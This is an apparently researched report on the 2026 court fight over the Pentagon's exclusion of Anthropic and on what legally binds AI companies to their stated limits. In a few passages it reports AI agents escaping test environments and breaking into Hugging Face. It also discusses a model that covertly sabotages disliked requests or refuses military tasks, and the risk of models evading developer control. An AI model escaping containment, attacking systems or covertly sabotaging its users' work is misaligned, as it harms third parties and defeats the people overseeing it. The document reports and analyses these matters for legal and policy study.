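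The majority is right that testing can miss a rare refusal, and a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail. But every supplier's model carries this risk, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed in its willingness to refuse, though its two red lines for the Pentagon existed only in the contract.

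The two courts also treated the requirement about less intrusive measures differently, though both statutes word it the same way. Lin looked for evidence that the Pentagon had considered alternatives and found none. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" because examining how each contractor used Claude would be slow, costly and uncertain.

On the question of notice, the majority held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections later because it needed to act quickly. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference, since the company had "already mounted a failed challenge". But Hegseth was poorly placed to judge that challenge, because he had announced on February 27 that his decision was final.

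### Did the government punish speech or a refusal?

The D.C. Circuit agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but disagreed about why the Pentagon excluded the company. In the court's view, the Pentagon did so because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI.

The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different measures. A disputed contract term can explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own supply chain, but it cannot easily explain why every other agency had to stop using Claude, or why military contractors had to end even their non-military business with Anthropic. Lin reviewed those last two measures, but the D.C. Circuit did not.

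The courts also focused on different speech by Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit contrasted the refusal with the company's support for regulation, which it had voiced for years without being punished. Judge Lin relied mainly on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, just before the government acted.

Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view. He tied it to the contract and issued it two days before Amodei's public statement, although newspapers had already reported the dispute. The ultimatum also weakens Lin's inference that signing would not have helped, because Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid the designation by signing.

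Lin's best evidence is how the government behaved after the designation. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Officials who believed Anthropic might sabotage its software would hardly have done this.

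That evidence shows the stated security risk was probably not the real reason, but it does not show that speech was. The Pentagon may have used the designation mainly to pressure Anthropic in the negotiations. If so, the D.C. Circuit was right that the refusal caused the exclusion, and Lin was right to doubt the official explanation.

Lin's finding of retaliation depended on the government's failure to prove that it would have punished a silent refusal in the same way. If the government could prove that in another case, the supplier would have to rely on the statute or on due process. A company that publishes its red lines and reasons may therefore have more legal protection than one that keeps them private, at least before a judge who follows Lin's reasoning.

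### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the panel, would have ruled for Anthropic under the 2018 act as well. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggested to her that Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her conclusion that the act does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Krumins and Ligon mistakenly report that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition.

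Henderson's reading distinguishes a supplier that writes a restriction into its contract and tells the customer about it from one that says nothing and trains its model to give bad answers to requests the supplier dislikes. The majority's definition treats them alike. The second supplier is much more dangerous because its customer does not know about the restriction, and so cannot plan around it, negotiate or buy elsewhere.

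The majority could answer that a model that fails in battle does the same damage whether or not its maker was honest. But the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two restrictions in advance, so they were unlikely to surprise an officer in the way the majority feared. The majority's argument is stronger for the general principles Anthropic trains into Claude, because nobody can list every request they might lead Claude to refuse.

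Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority's method, objecting that it took the meanings of key terms from a dictionary when the legislative history shows that Congress had different threats in mind.

Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

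### What a refusal can now cost

The rulings concern what the government may do to a company that refuses its demands. Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its red lines or ruled on Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude.

Nobody disputed that the government may stop buying from the company. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. Lin's order bars the government from retaliating against the company's speech by extending the ban to every other agency or to contractors' private business.

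The measures that survive could still be expensive for Anthropic. It told Lin that the full set would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it about their concerns. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring, but by then Lin had suspended most of the measures.

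Contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that builds radar for the Pentagon and uses Claude in its accounts department might find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that its use of Claude is separate from the radar work.

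Other AI developers have reason to worry about the majority's reading, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's advertised power to block requests fits the words "deny" and "manipulate" better than a contract clause the supplier cannot enforce. OpenAI is protected for now because the Pentagon is satisfied with its terms, but the Pentagon could change its mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it adds to contractors' uncertainty.

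The D.C. Circuit's ruling is also a stronger precedent than Lin's. Only that court reviews exclusions under the 2018 act, so its reading applies to every supplier unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's order binds the parties, but other judges may follow her reasoning or not. An official who wants to exclude another company for refusing a contract term therefore has good reason to use the 2018 act.

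That company could try to distinguish its case from Anthropic's by pointing out that its model had never refused a government task, or that the company itself had never questioned an operation. This argument could work if the majority in the September ruling needed those facts about Anthropic to find a risk, but not if training restrictions into a model is enough.

Neither court decided what Anthropic's red lines cover. They did not need to, because the parties agreed that Anthropic had refused to drop them. The wording in the D.C. Circuit's opinion varies, and its introduction refers to "domestic surveillance" without the word "mass". The opinion's example of autonomous warfare is a use of Claude that "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target" and then launches a strike. That description would also fit the missile defence that Anthropic was willing to allow.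 If the two sides negotiate again, they will still have to settle what both restrictions cover.

### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the exclusion remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an alternative reading they could adopt.

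In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction from March to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. The government would have to appeal separately to overturn the permanent injunction Lin issued in August. She refused to delay that order by even seven days, noting that the government had complied with the preliminary injunction for five months without showing any harm. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both final rulings could face years of appeals.

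If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, a supplier could openly insist on a restriction without becoming a supply chain risk under either statute, though the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from the supplier.

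## What can hold a company to an earlier refusal

The rulings on Anthropic's exclusion would not stop the company from accepting the Pentagon's terms next year. Regulators, investors, employees and customers might object if it did, but most of them either have no formal power or can act only against a false statement.

### Promises to consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, whether or not the company meant to. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so someone who chose a chatbot because its maker refused surveillance work cannot sue under it.

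The FTC has used Section 5 to hold companies to their privacy policies. In 2004, it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. Gateway had rewritten its policy to permit the rentals, and the FTC also objected that the company applied the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled.

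A company that publicly ruled out surveillance work while secretly selling it would be in a similar position to Gateway before it rewrote its policy. The FTC would have a weaker case if the company announced the change first, because an AI company's users can cancel their subscriptions when they learn that it has dropped a red line, whereas Gateway still held information that people had given it under the old promise. Section 5 therefore does more to deter secret reversals than open ones.

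The FTC opened a safety investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, after AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In October it reportedly sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials could show what the companies had promised the public, but the reported subjects do not include military or surveillance contracts.

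An FTC case over an abandoned military red line seems unlikely for now. The president nominates the agency's commissioners, who would find it awkward to punish a company for accepting terms the Pentagon demanded.

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and don't answer to the president. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, claiming that the company had aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026)). California sued OpenAI on November 16 under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit concerns a July attack in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming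 to test such models under strict control, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

These suits are about safety, but the same theory could apply to some of companies' claims about military work. OpenAI said in February that it could "independently verify" that the Pentagon respected its red lines. A court could test that claim against evidence of what OpenAI's engineers and classifiers had access to. A promise not to support mass surveillance would be harder to test, because the company could argue about what "mass" means.

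California had additional leverage over OpenAI because the company began as a charity. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the state negotiated concessions, including a promise that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). A company cannot withdraw a promise to a regulator as easily as one on its website. But this promise is vague, and a state has no such leverage over a developer that never held charitable assets.

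### Promises to investors

Shareholders can sue a company for misleading them about a fact that matters to the value of their shares. Courts have usually dismissed such claims when they rested on a code of conduct. A leading case is the Ninth Circuit's 2017 decision in *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard*.

Hewlett-Packard (HP) had promoted its ethics code after an earlier scandal. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation found that he had broken the code, partly through inaccurate expense reports that concealed his relationship with a contractor. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued, arguing that HP had misled investors by advertising standards its chief executive was ignoring. The court rejected that argument, holding that a code of conduct describes how a company hopes its people will behave and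 does not guarantee that they do. Otherwise, every breach of a code could become a securities fraud case.

For the same reason, Google's 2018 promise to weigh benefits against risks would probably not support a claim. Google's statement that it would not design or deploy weapons was more definite, and an investor could try to prove it false. The whistleblower in the CloudEx case made this kind of argument to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

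Even a definite promise is hard for investors to enforce, because they must show that they lost money when the truth came out. If Google's shares rose on news of a military contract, its investors would have nothing to recover, even if the contract clearly broke the promise. The SEC can bring a case without proving such a loss, but it does not have to act on a complaint.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than consumer or securities law by requiring a company to do what it has said it will do. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a safety framework and comply with it. ARI, an advocacy group, credits the law in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) with making developers "legally accountable to their own commitments", though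 it considers transparency insufficient. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

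- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Most of the uses that companies have ruled out since 2018 fall outside this definition.

| Use of the model | Does the duty to follow the framework apply? |
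|---|---|
| A federal agency tracks millions of Americans | No, because surveillance is not one of the listed harms |
| The Pentagon lawfully uses it to direct an autonomous weapon | No, because the act excludes lawful federal activity |
| A foreign army's autonomous weapon unlawfully kills more than 50 civilians in one attack | Possibly, if the developer's framework covers that risk |
| A terrorist group gets expert help with a chemical weapon | Yes, if the developer omitted safeguards its framework promised |

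The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" was one of several changes that narrowed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. That exception does not mention intermediaries, so if the Pentagon gets a model through Palantir, the developer's contract with Palantir would not override the act, though the exclusion for lawful federal activity would still apply.

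A company probably could not bind itself by adding a ban on surveillance to its framework. The act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that a surveillance clause was not legally part of it.

SB 53's one provision on usage policies requires a developer to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" when it releases a new model. It does not require the developer to keep those restrictions. The developer also need not disclose a government exception, because an exception for chosen customers is not generally applicable.

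### A disputed reading of OpenAI's framework

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about how to interpret OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework, which required special safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage and similar behaviour.

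OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The company also conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

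OpenAI had interpreted its safety framework narrowly, much as Google did with its 2018 principles when it signed the Nimbus contract. Unlike Google, OpenAI published its interpretation, but it did so alongside the model that depended on it, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original text was clear. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the office took the case to court, a judge could decide what a company's published commitment meant. No judge has done so for any of the red lines on weapons or surveillance.

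The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training. Companies may want a rule to bind everyone once they expect to follow it themselves, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that the change could also create an obstacle for OpenAI's competitors.

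### How Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their own conditions

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. No law requires the same when a company changes a red line on weapons or surveillance.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that needed stronger security, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some threats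 from insiders. In February 2026, it dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

Both companies announced these changes and gave reasons. Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone would help less careful developers take the lead. That is a serious concern when the danger comes from the most advanced model, whoever builds it. But a promise that depends on competitors' behaviour is weak when several companies make it, because once one relaxes its safeguards, the others can cite it as justification.

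Anthropic kept its two Pentagon restrictions even when competitors accepted terms that it had refused, and in the same month that it gave up its commitment to pause. These decisions are compatible because others may build equally dangerous models if Anthropic stops training its own, whereas refusing to help with mass surveillance at least keeps its model out of that work. Anthropic could still have argued for dropping the restrictions because a less scrupulous competitor would serve the Pentagon instead. It accepted the risk of losing ground to such a competitor on surveillance and weapons, but not on the pace of AI development.

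### Employees

Employees can embarrass a company, refuse an assignment or leave, but they have seldom had a legal right to make it keep a red line. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers that a customer is using a model to watch protesters would usually have to rely on more general laws for protection.

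Employee pressure had mixed results in 2026. Google employees sent their letter against classified work only hours before news of the deal. Staff had more influence in 2018, when management still had to decide whether to renew Maven. OpenAI's employees also complained after the fact, and management still obtained new terms, but users and the press had complained too, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to employees.

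The OpenAI and Google employees who filed a court brief supporting Anthropic were defending a competitor's right to refuse terms like those their own employers had accepted. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have changed OpenAI's or Google's contracts, but it would have made it safer for those companies to refuse in future. That is a sensible goal for employees who expect to argue for a refusal themselves.

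In July 2026, 1,134 people in the AI industry asked the US government for a way to slow the race to build more powerful models. One of them, a Google DeepMind employee, argued that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" The same doubt applies to red lines, because if employees persuade one company to refuse a contract, the work may just go to a company whose staff object less.

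### Customers and shareholders

Customers can punish a company more quickly than a court can, but their reasons are hard to measure. Some ChatGPT users switched to Claude over the Pentagon deal. Anthropic's revenue also grew that spring, but the growth does not show how many customers were rewarding its refusal, because businesses also choose a model for its quality and price. A defence contractor that uses Claude has a strong commercial reason to want the dispute over, whatever it thinks of surveillance.

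Shareholders of a listed company can put proposals to a vote, though most are only advisory. In 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on a proposal to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board found that it did not threaten civil rights. It received about 2 percent of the votes, and a second proposal, for an independent study of the risks, received about 28 percent. Amazon paused police use of the technology the following year, during the George Floyd protests, which probably influenced the decision more than the votes did.

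The same pattern suggests that investors are more willing to ask for information than to forbid a sale. At Alphabet, even a request for information is hard to pass because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control more than half of the votes. The board opposed the 2025 proposal for an audit of military and surveillance customers, and it could not have passed without the support of at least one founder.

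### Watchdogs and scorecards

Someone has to notice that a company has changed its position before anyone can object. Services such as ConductAtlas save versions of company policies, which makes a deletion easy to prove. The saved versions don't show whether a company has started interpreting the same words differently, or what is in a classified contract. The Midas Project compares companies' promises with their releases. Its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had more force than ordinary criticism because the attorney general could act on it under SB 53.

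Without such a law, critics can ask for an explanation but cannot compel one. NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) said that Google had replaced a clear commitment with an "almost meaningless reference to human rights". It called on the company to justify the change and specify its new safeguards.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether AI companies had kept eight voluntary commitments made to the White House from 2023 on, covering matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

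The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent, and Palantir scored 37. Apple, which had signed later than the others, scored 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

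A zero may mean only that a company disclosed nothing, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but several of these made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for positive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta's partnerships with child protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

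The two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the items, partly because the commitments were vague, such as one to "advance privacy" in general. If trained researchers working from the same documents disagree this often, a company can usually find a favourable interpretation easily. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what a company must do and what evidence would show that it has done so.

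There is less evidence about the commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to explain when a risk would be too great for them to develop or deploy a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025, but this count doesn't measure whether the companies followed them.

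Neither set of commitments ruled out military or surveillance customers. OpenAI earned the highest score in the White House study for a period in which it deleted its ban on "military and warfare" and announced its partnership with Anduril. A similar scorecard for red lines would need evidence of what companies sell and to whom, and companies publish that much less often than their safety tests.

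### Company refusals or legislation

EFF supported Anthropic in court but doesn't want people's privacy to depend on decisions like Anthropic's. EFF welcomed the company's refusal in March 2026 but called such refusals "not a sustainable or reliable solution to build our rights on". After Judge Lin's ruling, EFF (2026) criticised a system in which a few people in the military and at an AI company decide in private how much surveillance the public will face. It wants Congress and the courts to set the limits.

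Dario Amodei largely agrees. Asked in an interview about the government's bulk purchases of data about Americans, he said, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job". Such purchases are already common. Customs and Border Protection has bought data from the online advertising industry, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used a tool that maps millions of people's devices from purchased phone data. If one AI supplier refused to analyse the data, either agency could look for another.

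The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to demand. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2024, but the Senate did not.

If the act had become law, it would have removed much of the dispute over purchased data. The "any lawful use" contracts that the Pentagon signed in 2026 depend on what the law allows, so a new prohibition would narrow all of them without renegotiation. It would also cover companies that had never refused anything, whereas Anthropic's refusal restricted only Claude.

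The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, put more weight on what companies can do in the meantime. ACLU and CDT (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that applying AI to the government's huge collections of data can invade privacy, chill speech and enable discriminatory profiling. They argued that Anthropic's advocacy for strict limits is critical because existing law does not adequately protect people from these harms.

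Like EFF, the ACLU complains that privacy law is decades out of date, and EFF does not want companies to stop refusing, so the two positions differ mainly in emphasis. EFF worries that people will mistake a company's decision for a right, while the ACLU and CDT worry about what happens before Congress acts. A refusal can delay a harmful use and force officials to explain publicly why they want it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made purchased location data a national issue, and OpenAI then negotiated a clause on it.

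Legislation can also be weaker than the refusal it replaces. Congress might authorise surveillance that Anthropic would still reject, and the company could then refuse only by openly disagreeing with elected legislators. Lawmakers may also exempt the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act tightly restricts several kinds of surveillance, but as NYU Stern notes, it excludes military applications. A European army must still follow the laws of war when it uses AI, but its suppliers have no reason under the AI Act to refuse.
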